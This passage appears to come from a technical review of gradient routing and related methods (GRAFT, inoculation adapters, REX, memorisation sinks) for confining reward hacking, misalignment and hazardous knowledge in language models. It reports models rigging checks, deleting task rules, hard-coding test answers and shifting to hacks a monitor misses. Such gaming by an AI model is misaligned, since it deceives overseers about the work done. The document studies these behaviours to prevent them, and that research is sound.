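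The model can hack the game by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detects every hack of the first kind and none of the others. Before the experiment, Ward, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that made it hack in 4.7% of its attempts. They used ordinary programming problems as the anchor tasks, which made up about 6% of the attempts.

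With no intervention, the model rigged the check in most of its attempts. In two of the three runs, training collapsed and the model ended up much worse at the game than before. A penalty for flagged attempts stopped the model from rigging the check, but it learned instead to delete the rule about using each number once, which it did in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the monitor might have thought this model never cheated.

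With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of its attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter cut the rate to 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. On a version of the game that can't be hacked, the model without the forget adapter had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's (19 according to figures elsewhere in the paper).

In one control, every attempt updated both adapters. Deleting one of them left a model that solved about as many puzzles but hacked in about 22% of its attempts, so deleting half of the new parameters isn't enough to prevent hacking. In another control, the model trained only on the anchor tasks. It didn't learn to hack, but it improved only slightly at Countdown, so most of GRAFT's improvement came from training on the game itself.

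GRAFT's advantage depends partly on every puzzle being hackable. In another version of the experiment, half of the prompts told the model that the environment would ignore any changes to the check. All the methods then improved the model's play by about the same amount. An inoculation prompt, which tells the model to cheat during training, did as well as GRAFT on both measures.

### What the forget adapter learned

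Ward, Hu and colleagues also tested the Countdown model on two sets of programming problems, adapted so that the model could cheat in similar ways.

| Model | Hack rate on HumanEval | Hack rate on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model with both adapters mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers to the visible tests. It couldn't have learned this in Countdown, where each puzzle is a single case with no further tests. The forget adapter had therefore learned something more general than one trick, but much less than a character with its own parameters.

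This generality has limits. The researchers tried five other prompt formats that looked less like the ones in training. In one of them, the model with both adapters still hacked by writing in the expected answers, but in the other four it hacked about as often as the base model. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the share of problems solved in those four by 3 to 7 percentage points, so the adapter had also learned something useful.

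### Six small environments

In Countdown, the model never adopted the hacks that the monitor missed. Ward, Hu and colleagues ran a harder test with SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns a reward for a correct answer. On questions about color, it also earns a small bonus for using each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches all of them except "indeed". In other environments, the model can earn extra reward by flattering the user or by copying a list it should sort. Half the prompts in each environment offer no reward for hacking.

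Penalizing or discarding flagged attempts produced models that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT produced the least hacking in all six environments. Its models still did better at the intended tasks than the base model, but often worse than models trained with penalties.

This version of GRAFT also uses some penalties. Ward, Hu and colleagues struggled to design separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same environment with the forget adapter off and penalized whatever the monitor flagged. One attempt in five was run this way. The model that the developer would deploy was therefore penalized during training, although much less than a model trained with penalties throughout.

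Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the environments and below the base model's in a third. Co-adaptation would explain this, since nothing had trained the retain adapter to produce good answers alone. In Countdown, leaving out the anchor tasks made no significant difference, but Ward, Hu and colleagues suspect it would have mattered with longer training.

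The researchers then made the monitor miss many of the hacks it could in principle detect. GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only a random 10% of these hacks, and it left less hacking than penalties did at every detection rate.

How well GRAFT works can depend more on which hacks the monitor catches than on how many. In an environment about adding numbers, the monitor caught "indeed" and missed the three other words. When the researchers swapped them, so that the monitor caught those three and missed "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap made little difference in two other environments, where the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks.

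### Learning from transcripts that contain cheating

GRAFT can also be used for ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples. Ward, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on transcripts of leading AI models working through programming tasks over many turns. Half of the transcripts contained reward hacking. The researchers labeled a random fifth of the hacking transcripts, or 10% of all the data, and routed them to the forget adapter. For anchor training they used 1% of the unlabeled transcripts, although about 44% of the unlabeled ones also contained hacking. They consider this acceptable in fine-tuning because the dataset is fixed, so the model can't make hacks more common during training, as it could in reinforcement learning.

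They tested the models on 99 new tasks whose checks have exploitable flaws, first with normal instructions and then with a prompt that explicitly tells the model to pass the checks without doing the task. The approximate hack rates with this second prompt were:

| Model | Hack rate when told to hack |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 30% |
| Fine-tuned with every hack filtered out | 30% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | 80% |
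| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT's model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. The researchers read its transcripts and found no attempts to hack.

Perfect filtering left the hack rate where it was before fine-tuning, but GRAFT reduced it well below that level, to zero, so the retain adapter must have learned something that works against hacking. The forget adapter may have pushed the model so strongly toward hacking that the retain adapter had to push the other way on honest transcripts. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave only the push toward honesty, and part of the reduction would come from that push rather than from removing a confined behavior. Ward, Hu and colleagues note that ignoring the instruction to hack may not be desirable, and present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a tendency.

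With normal instructions, the hack rate was below about 5% for almost every method, and the model with two adapters but no routing solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model. Each method was also trained only once, so the experiment is better evidence that GRAFT can have a large effect than of how reliably it does.

### Three explanations

Undetected hacks receive a high reward and update GRAFT's retain adapter, so Ward, Hu and colleagues suggest three ways to limit how much the adapter learns from them.

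The first explanation, called "preempting exploration", applies only to reinforcement learning. If the model already earns the full reward with a hack that the monitor catches, it has little to gain from discovering another one. This fits Countdown, where the other hacks never became common. It can't explain the fine-tuning result, where the transcripts were fixed in advance, or the results in the toy environments where the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training.

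Either of the other two mechanisms, inoculation and absorption, could apply in those cases. Inoculation makes the updates smaller, and absorption reduces the retain adapter's share of each update.

Countdown is therefore a weaker test of GRAFT than it appears from the results. Undetected hacks were rare, so the retain adapter had little opportunity to learn from them. The toy environments provide better evidence that GRAFT can work when such hacks are common, but they involve a tiny model and hacks as simple as adding a word.

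### When routing fails and when penalties work

Because GRAFT doesn't change the reward, the model may produce only hacks, which leaves the retain adapter with no honest attempts to learn from. This happened in a version of the sorting environment in which the model couldn't easily tell which prompts rewarded copying the list. It copied the list every time. Penalties worked slightly better there because they made honest attempts worthwhile on more prompts.

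GRAFT can also fail because the forget adapter learns part of the intended skill, which is then lost when the adapter is removed, or because what the adapter learns from the flagged hacks doesn't carry over to other hacks. The swapped words in the addition environment may be an example of the second problem. Ward, Hu and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of undetected hacking against the loss of performance. They note that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

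They also chose environments in which penalties fail, and didn't measure how often that happens in practice. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods for preventing reward hacking, suggests that penalties can work even with a poor monitor. Its experiments use Qwen3-4B and programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution, and the model can overwrite that function by defining its own. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After reinforcement learning with no intervention, it hacked 79% of the time.

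Penalties based on a perfect monitor reduced hacking to about zero. Another language model, used as the monitor, correctly classified only about half of the attempts but caught roughly 85–95% of the hacks. Penalizing what it flagged still protected against hacking, but the model being trained learned less about programming because the penalties also fell on many honest attempts. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in one run that penalized flagged attempts and in four that discarded them, out of the same number of runs for each method.

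The model showed some signs of getting past the monitors. In one run its responses grew much longer, and the language model acting as monitor was less accurate on long responses. But most of these monitors made errors on every kind of hack, whereas Ward, Hu and colleagues designed theirs to miss some kinds entirely. GRAFT's advantage over penalties is likely to depend on which of these two types of monitor a developer's real one more closely resembles.

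### Inoculation

Several other methods make a model misbehave during training so that it learns less of the bad behavior. If something temporary already accounts for the bad behavior in the training data, training builds less of that behavior into the weights the developer keeps.

| Method | What the trainer adds during training | What the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | An instruction to behave badly | A prompt that reliably brings out the behavior |
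| Preventative steering | A fixed direction in the model's activations | A way to compute a direction for the behavior |
| Inoculation adapter | A frozen adapter that produces the behavior | Examples of the behavior by itself |
| GRAFT | A forget adapter that learns along with the rest | A monitor that flags some instances |

Ward, Hu and colleagues describe GRAFT as a member of this family of methods in which the model acquires its inoculation during training. In Countdown, inoculation prompts and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and left the model worse at the game than GRAFT did. In the `run_tests()` experiments, some runs with inoculation prompts ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt described the loophole in detail and harmed the model's programming ability the most.

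Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compare these methods in fine-tuning on data that combine a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one of nine setups, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. Fine-tuning on such advice can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without becoming malicious.

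The researchers first trained an adapter on ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be malicious. They froze this adapter, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on the French advice. Then they discarded the first adapter. In this setup, the method suppressed malicious behavior more than inoculation prompts did, and the model spoke French about as reliably.

Example-by-example routing would have worked poorly on these data because every document was both French and reckless. A perfect monitor would have sent all of them to the forget adapter, leaving none to train the other adapter in French. An inoculation adapter doesn't require any individual document to be free of recklessness.

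Averaged over the nine setups, the basic inoculation adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but left the model with less of the wanted one than inoculation prompts or preventative steering did. Two gated variants, which learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say the size of any advantage over the older methods remains uncertain.

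Control experiments support the explanation more strongly. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had about the same effect as no intervention. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in some setups, but significantly less than the matching one. The adapter's content therefore matters, not just its presence during training. But the examples used to train it don't have to resemble the task. Adapters trained on different source material worked about as well as those trained on a rewritten version of the same data.

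### Behaviors that a prompt can't bring out

An inoculation prompt is of little use if the model refuses to follow it or doesn't know how. Riché and colleagues tested this in three cases: hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to produce; flattery, in a model that hadn't learned to follow instructions; and a new skill, writing in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. In the third case, they trained a model on French text in the cipher and wanted it to learn French but not the cipher.

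With all three kinds of inoculation adapter, the models learned to speak French, although they had never seen an unencoded French word in training, and they didn't reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompts didn't stop the models from learning the cipher. Inoculation adapters also suppressed the hate speech, and they were the only methods that partly suppressed the flattery. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three cases.

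Another weakness of prompts is that a model trained with an instruction to be malicious may learn to be malicious when it sees a roughly similar instruction. Riché and colleagues found that several harmless prompts could bring the behavior back, including "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Prompts with similar wording, or on the same topic as the training data, could also do this. They call these surprising backdoors.

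The basic inoculation adapter added no backdoors in the three setups Riché and colleagues tested. They suggest that a model trained with an adapter may also learn to behave badly only when the adapter is present, but no user can type the adapter into a prompt. The variant that kept the most of the wanted trait had clear backdoors in two of the setups, though they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompts. An automated search for other prompts that bring out harmful behavior found none that made models trained with the basic adapter or the other variant significantly worse than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that the backdoors are gone. GRAFT also deletes its forget adapter, so the same reasoning should apply to it, and the model that refused to hack on request is consistent with that.

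### Routing without labels

All of these methods require someone to say in advance what the bad behavior looks like. In July 2026, a researcher tried to reduce this requirement to about 20 pairs of programming solutions, each with one honest and one hacked solution. The average difference between the model's activations on the hacked and honest solutions gives a steering vector, a direction that should correspond to hacking. The researcher planned to measure how far each new attempt pointed in this direction and route its gradient accordingly, without a monitor. The experiments used Qwen3-4B and the same `run_tests()` loophole.

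At first this seemed to work, and the deployed model never hacked. But a direction computed from the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had added hacked solutions from another source to the early batches, while the honest solutions all came from the model itself. Almost any meaningful direction was enough to distinguish the two sources. Without this flaw, none of the steering vectors was accurate enough to use for routing.

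The researcher then dropped the masks and used the direction only to set the starting weights of two adapters, one pointing toward hacking and the other away from it. If absorption works as its proponents believe, these starting weights might be enough to make the hacking collect in the first adapter. With both adapters on, the trained model hacked in 53% of its attempts. Removing the first adapter lowered the rate to 19.5%, a reduction of about 63%. The model solved 17% of the problems.

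In a control run with the two starting directions swapped, the model hacked in 22% of its attempts and solved 15% of the problems after removal. These figures are close to those of the main run, and each test used only 32 problems, so the results don't show that the direction of the head start made much difference.

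## What confinement costs and what else it changes

Basic gradient routing changes only the backward pass. The designated region is still active in the forward pass during training, so the core parameters can come to depend on it, even for subjects unrelated to the knowledge the trainer wants to remove. Because of this co-adaptation, deleting the region can also worsen the model's performance on those subjects.

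### How the core comes to depend on the region

Suppose a region has trained on virology papers until its weight b is 0.4, and it is also active on ordinary text. The network's output on ordinary text is a + b, where a is a weight in the core, and the correct output is 1. The masks work perfectly, so ordinary text changes only a. Because b already contributes 0.4, a stops growing at 0.6. Deleting the region then lowers the output on ordinary text from 1 to 0.6, although the region learned nothing from ordinary text.

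The trainer could prevent this by switching the region off on ordinary text. The core weight would then reach 1, and deleting the region would do no harm. But a customer who is allowed to use the region would get an output of 1.4 on ordinary text. If the region runs on a share p of the ordinary examples, the core weight with the lowest average squared error is a = 1 − 0.4p.

| Share of ordinary text on which the region runs | Output without the region | Output with the region |
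|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Roland and colleagues found the same pattern on the children's stories when they varied GRAM's core robustness, the probability that a random module runs on a batch of general text. With the probability at 0, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one module on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At 1, the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79, because the core had never run without a module during training.

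Unlike the fixed weight b, GRAM's modules learn from the general text they run on, so they can learn to interfere less with the core. This makes them less specialized, and over the whole range of probabilities the ratio on the topics kept fell from 1.05 to 0.92. Removal improved slightly, from 0.77 to 0.71. Roland and colleagues recommend a probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

### The virology experiment

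Deletion can do a lot of damage when nothing prepares the core for it, as happened when Cloud and colleagues tried to remove virology from the larger model by routing 20 tokens. Every other token could also train the 640 neurons they later deleted, and the model was never trained without those neurons.

| Test text | Loss before deletion | Loss after deletion | Loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
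| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Deleting the region hurt the model's predictions on general text more than on biology text, so the region clearly failed the selectivity test. Perplexity on web text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from about 19 to about 130.

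The repair used about 4.2 million tokens of web text, and the deleted neurons stayed at zero throughout. The remaining damage was larger on biology than on web text only after both this repair and the brief retraining on two biology texts.

The quick recovery on web text is consistent with co-adaptation. In the toy network, retraining only has to raise one of the core's weights from 0.6 to 1, not teach it the subject again. The slower recovery on biology is harder to interpret because, as a reader objected in an online discussion, the model was trained on much less of it. The developers responded by retraining the damaged model on the original training mixture, which included some of the biology texts, and repeated this 12 times with different data. The loss on web text returned almost to its starting value, but the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above where it started.

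The effect is smaller under a fairer test, but it remains. It could still partly reflect how rare biology was in the mixture, since the model trains less on a rare subject during any repair. The experiment also had no comparison model trained without the biology texts, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.182 can't be converted into a share of the knowledge removed. The experiment is decent evidence that the routing made biology harder to recover than general English, but only weak evidence that the neurons held most of the model's virology.

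Text from the smaller story models shows this kind of damage. A model trained without forest stories, given an opening about a big oak tree, wrote fluently about a shiny character named Bob who goes to the store for thread, apparently without having learned what an oak tree is. The routed model, after deletion, produced sentences like "So one day it got a yummy." It did better with an opening about a girl named Lily, but still wrote that she saw "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty." The routed model's higher loss on forest stories therefore came partly from broken English, which filtering doesn't cause.

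### What successful versions add

The methods that work best combine masks with other measures, each of which deals with a different problem.

| Addition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty on activations | A region can represent data that never trained it |
| Running general data without the region | The core comes to depend on the region |
| Running some general data with the region | Switching the region on disturbs the core |
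| Repair training after deletion | The remaining parameters still expect the region's output |
| Separate optimizers for the core and each region | Parameters can move on steps when they should not learn |
| Anchor tasks in reinforcement learning | The part that the developer keeps has never acted alone |

The sparsity penalty was needed to split the encoding of handwritten digits, but it explains little about the language models. In the story experiment, the penalty was so small that adding it left the average loss on forest stories unchanged at 1.47. The problem there was damage from deletion, which a penalty on activations does little to prevent.

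Separate optimizers are necessary because a zero gradient doesn't always keep a parameter still. AdamW, the usual optimizer, moves each parameter according to a running average of its recent gradients and shrinks it slightly at every step. A virology module might get a useful gradient on one batch in a hundred. With a shared optimizer, its parameters would keep moving and shrinking during the other 99. If the module has its own optimizer, the trainer can skip those steps, as Roland and colleagues do.

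Repair takes little effort, but whether it is safe depends on what the developer removed. Cloud and colleagues argue that if the features needed for a capability are really gone, the developer can freeze the remaining features and train new layers on top of them, and no amount of this training will rebuild the missing information. Further training can, however, teach a removed disposition again, so they suggest repairing a model that has had one removed only on reliable, fully labeled data. Anchor tasks avoid much of the problem by giving the retained part practice during the original training. Without them, performance collapsed in some of the small reinforcement learning environments.

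### How much the core should learn

Cloud and colleagues report that their results are sensitive to which data is routed, which region receives it and the mask weights. This makes it hard to balance removal against general performance. In GRAM, a single setting, the auxiliary spread, controls much of this balance. It is the probability that a batch on a restricted topic also updates the core. Roland and colleagues varied it on the children's stories while keeping the core robustness at 0.5.

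| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With a spread of 0, restricted stories never change the core. Deletion is most effective at this setting, but the model is worse at everything else, including the topics whose modules are on. The model is better at everything with a spread of 1, where every restricted story also trains the core, but fine-tuning on a few stories then restores nearly all of what deletion removed.

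The second row also shows that the masks were needed. At a spread of 1 they no longer protect the core from anything, and a module differs from the core only because it doesn't run on the other restricted topics and runs on just part of the general text. That difference was not enough to confine a topic. The models with millions of overlapping sink regions do confine facts without backward masks, but each of those facts appears in a single article. A story topic comes up in thousands of stories, so the core is regularly trained on it.

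Adapters on a filtered model have no equivalent setting that lets a developer loosen the separation in exchange for a more capable model. Roland and colleagues could shift training from the adapters to the frozen model, which raised the ratio on general stories from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered the ratio on the topics kept from 1.06 to 0.90. Removal hardly changed, which makes adapters easier to tune.

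Details of the training code can matter as much as these settings, as in the case of GRAM's unusually high virology score at 5 billion parameters. Large training runs compute the gradient for each update from several small batches. In GRAM's smaller runs, all the small batches behind an update had the same label and masks, so one update might come entirely from virology papers and the next from general text. For the 5-billion-parameter run, the researchers rewrote the code to mix labels within an update while keeping each module's gradients separate.

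At 200 million parameters, the new code raised GRAM's ratio on the kept domain from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on the removed domains almost unchanged, at 0.69 instead of 0.70. In earlier runs, the model was trained on the restricted domains three or four times as often to make up for the old code's weakness. The 5-billion-parameter run used the new code but kept the extra repetitions, so the model learned more virology than intended. The researchers now believe GRAM doesn't need the repetitions.

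Roland and colleagues think the old code diluted the modules' updates with gradients from general text. That can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary model with no modules improved too, from 0.76 to 1.00. Much of the gain must have come from mixing labels within each update. Each version ran only once, so the exact numbers may not replicate, but this difference is larger than most of the differences between methods in the main comparison.

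### Moving knowledge after training

Confining knowledge in a model that is already trained would be much more convenient than training a new one. The developers of gradient routing tried several ways of turning Expand, Route, Ablate into a fine-tuning method and reported in the same online discussion that none worked. One developer suspected that it is too late to confine knowledge once a model's way of representing concepts is established, but added that this might just be a lack of imagination.

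Some later work has been more successful, including work on image classifiers. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a classifier whose training data included corrupted images, only some of which the developer has found. These images might have random wrong labels or contain a "poison trigger", a small visual pattern that makes the classifier assign any image with that pattern to a chosen class.

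Removing the known corrupted images and training again doesn't solve the problem, because a new model can learn the trigger from a few undiscovered ones. REM therefore adds new neurons to the trained classifier and runs an existing unlearning method on the original parameters, using only the known corrupted images. To stay accurate, the classifier then needs further training on the remaining images, some of which are still corrupted. During this training, a special loss and masks direct the corruption into the new neurons, which the developer deletes or switches off afterward.

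Schoepf and colleagues tested REM with random wrong labels, with labels swapped between two classes and with a poison trigger, while varying the share of corrupted images the developer knew about from 10% to 100%. REM performed well across this range, whereas each earlier method failed in part of it. The unlearning method first has to remove the corruption from the original parameters, and the new neurons then take up corruption that would otherwise return, so REM doesn't really move old knowledge into new neurons. Correcting wrong labels is also a much narrower task than removing knowledge of virology, and correct answers on the test images don't show how hard the corruption would be to relearn.

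In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory try to move hazardous knowledge out of large language models that already have it. They work with three open mixture-of-experts models, two of which have 26 and 35 billion parameters. The method, called REX, has four main steps:

1. In each layer, the researchers count how often each expert runs on hazardous text and on general text. They copy the eight experts with the largest difference and weaken the originals.
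2. They train the model on both kinds of text, with masks that confine what it learns from hazardous text to the copies. Two extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
3. They delete the copies.
4. They apply a light version of RMU to the experts that remain.

The copies give REX a head start that new, randomly initialized neurons would lack. The second step also relies on forgetting. The original experts no longer train on hazardous text, so what they know about it should fade as they keep training on general text.

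In one of the models, Intern-S2, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%, so the copies had become important for biology in particular. But guessing gives 25%, so deleting the copies removed only about 28% of the accuracy above chance. RMU removed most of the remainder, lowering accuracy to 29.6%.

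The researchers conclude that the copies store the hazardous knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned model restores much of the accuracy. In Qwen3.5, another of the three models, the score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this rise. RMU scrambles the activations that the remaining experts produce on hazardous text, and the copies let that text bypass those experts. Knowledge still in the rest of the model could then show up again. Intern-S2 scored 64.3% without the copies before RMU was applied, which suggests that a lot of the knowledge remained outside the copies.

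REX holds up better than RMU during later training. The researchers fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science examples. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Original | REX | REX after fine-tuning | RMU | RMU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
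| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

The REX models had their copies during this fine-tuning and lost them only afterward, so removing the copies also removed anything they had learned. This is a realistic test for a developer who wants to finish training a model before releasing it. It doesn't cover someone who downloads the released model and fine-tunes it without the copies, let alone on virology papers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a REX model would relearn the knowledge as slowly as a model that never had it would learn it.

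### Subjects that overlap

The public REX models also lost 4 to 6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when the researchers removed biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the loss. In Gemma 4, REX and RMU removed similar amounts of hazardous knowledge and left the model with nearly the same scores on those ten subjects (59.8% and 60.4%).

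When two such different methods do the same damage to neighboring subjects, the subjects themselves may rely on some of the same features. Suppose virology depends on six features and vaccine design on seven, and they share three. Deleting all six virology features removes three of the seven that vaccine design needs. Deleting only the three that virology alone uses leaves half of virology in place, and someone who wants it back has to rebuild only the other half. Here, no choice of region passes both the removal test and the selectivity test.

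A trainer can sometimes avoid this by storing the shared features twice, once in the core and once in the region. That protects vaccine design but requires extra parameters and training. It doesn't make the remaining model any less dangerous, because the core still has half of virology. Roland and colleagues accept that when a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a permitted one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

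The damage in the Gemma 4 result could also come from the labels. REX and RMU used the same collection of hazardous texts, which included biology papers containing a great deal of harmless biology. Both methods may have removed that harmless knowledge because it was labeled hazardous. A more carefully chosen forget set would show how much of the damage comes from the labels and how much from the overlap between hazardous and harmless biology, and only the overlap limits what confinement can achieve.

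### From a tenfold cost to a few percent

In the online discussion of the original work, one commenter doubted that methods like gradient routing could ever have an "alignment tax", the extra resources or lost performance that come with making a model safer, below a factor of ten. One of the developers was more optimistic, giving around a 40% chance that a modest change of method would make localization much more stable and reduce the tax. The team was already considering masking parameters instead of activations.

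Later measurements support the optimistic view. Activation masks did set the model back substantially in the Wikipedia experiment, leaving it about as good as an ordinary model that had completed a fifth of its training. SGTM's parameter masks reduced the penalty on general knowledge to about 6% in the same setting. GRAM also lost about 6% on the children's stories, and little or nothing in the 800-million-parameter models. With half of the labels missing, it lost 4%.

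These figures for GRAM include the modules' computation, because Roland and colleagues shortened its training to match the ordinary model's total computation. They don't include storage. The four modules in the 800-million-parameter model add 197 million parameters, so a developer who keeps all of them has to store a model about a quarter larger. Each active module also makes the MLPs a tenth wider.

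REX has a different drawback. It starts from a finished model, so it can damage abilities the model already has. Besides the loss on biology, removing knowledge of cyberattacks from Gemma 4 lowered its score on grade-school math problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Fine-tuning raised the score to 69.9%, close to the 72.2% that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

Nobody has measured these drawbacks in models as large as the biggest commercial ones. Roland and colleagues point out that putting GRAM into production would take considerable engineering work, and they think the leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

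## How concentrated behaviors are when nobody directs the gradients

Almost all networks learn without gradient masks, so any concentration they have arises by itself. To measure it, researchers delete the neurons that seem to hold a memorized text, search for the weights that carry out one step of a task, or record which experts in a mixture of experts activate on which subjects. Their results differ, partly because they are looking for very different things: a memorized story, the operation of adding two numbers, or a villainous character.

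### Memorized stories and random strings

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a 344-million-parameter language model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. The model almost completely memorized the repeated stories. In a second version of the experiment, they attached strings of random tokens, called canaries, to the 100 repeated stories.

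They then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible. One learns a mask that prunes neurons, and the other, integrated gradients, estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction. They switched off the highest-ranked neurons in every layer and measured the loss on the repeated text and on new stories.

Canaries were relatively easy to remove, especially with integrated gradients, but natural stories were harder. Integrated gradients left much of the memorization of those stories in place, and both methods damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than they had in the canary experiment.

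A random string has almost nothing in common with other text, whereas a story about a lost dog uses the same grammar and plot as hundreds of others. The easiest way to memorize the story may be to adjust the features that already handle such stories. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network, in which training from certain starting weights leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose that memorizing a text requires a change of size Δ, and that the network already uses k directions for general features, with strengths σ₁ to σ_k. Storing the text in a new direction of its own adds Δ² to the sum. Spreading it over the old directions and one new one adds at most

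2Δ(σ₁ + … + σ_k)/(k + 1) + Δ²/(k + 1)

If Δ is 2, k is 9 and every σ is 1/18, separate storage adds 4 and spreading adds at most 0.6, so training doesn't end at the separate solution.

The proof rules out perfect separation but doesn't establish how thoroughly a real network mixes the two. Ghosal and colleagues go further than the proof when they suggest that entanglement is "inherent to current training methods". Their own canaries show that ordinary training can leave some memorized text fairly easy to remove.

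### Gradient masking on the same stories

Ghosal and colleagues also tried to separate the natural stories with gradient masks. The masks let the repeated stories update only one group of MLP neurons, and let all other stories update only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one and had a significantly higher loss on new stories, even before any neurons were deleted. Deleting the neurons assigned to the repeated stories raised the loss further, and this increase grew as training went on.

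The amount of routed data probably explains part of the slow learning. The repeated stories made up 12,800 of the 32,800 training stories, so the masks kept 39% of the training data from updating the neurons meant for general use.

The damage from deletion is an example of co-adaptation. For a simplified network that has taken N steps since it saw the memorized example, Ghosal and colleagues prove that deletion leaves a difference from a model that never saw it of at least a constant times

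Nγ(1 − γ)^N

where γ is the learning rate. They conclude that co-adaptation increases with training. But this expression peaks at about N = 1/γ and then falls toward zero, so the proof guarantees an increase only up to that point. Their masked model also never practiced without the neurons that they later deleted, as models trained with SGTM and GRAM do. The result is evidence against masks alone more than against gradient routing in general.

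Their alternative was an early form of the sink neurons described above. Every story trained the same 70% of the MLP neurons, plus a selection from the remaining 30% that was fixed for that story. With the sinks deleted, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose, but only to roughly two thirds that of a model that hadn't memorized them, so the shared neurons still held some of the memorized text.

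To see how memorization develops, Ghosal and colleagues tracked the loss on a single story that appeared in training every 40 steps. In the ordinary model, the loss fell each time the story appeared and rose again as training on other stories interfered, and these swings remained large late in training. The swings were smaller in the model with sinks. The researchers suggest that repeated forgetting and relearning spreads a memorized text through an ordinary network. If so, the spread depends on how often other examples disturb the same parameters, and it could differ a lot between a text that appears twice in training and a skill that the model uses in every sentence.

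### Pruning half a network

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tried to remove a concept from three small language models they had fine-tuned to recognize the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked all the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

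| Model and deleted neurons | Before | After deletion | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The experiment shows that half of the neurons are enough for the task. The quick recovery that Lo and colleagues emphasize is weaker evidence that the deleted concept had survived somewhere in the model. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs on the same kind of labeled data, so two epochs of retraining could have taught DistilBERT much of the task again.

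In DistilBERT, the deletion lowered the F1 score for place names by 95% and the score for all names by 96%, so it wasn't selective. In DistilGPT2, deleting a random half of the neurons did more harm than deleting the half that responded most distinctively to places. A strong response to a concept was therefore a poor guide to a neuron's importance.

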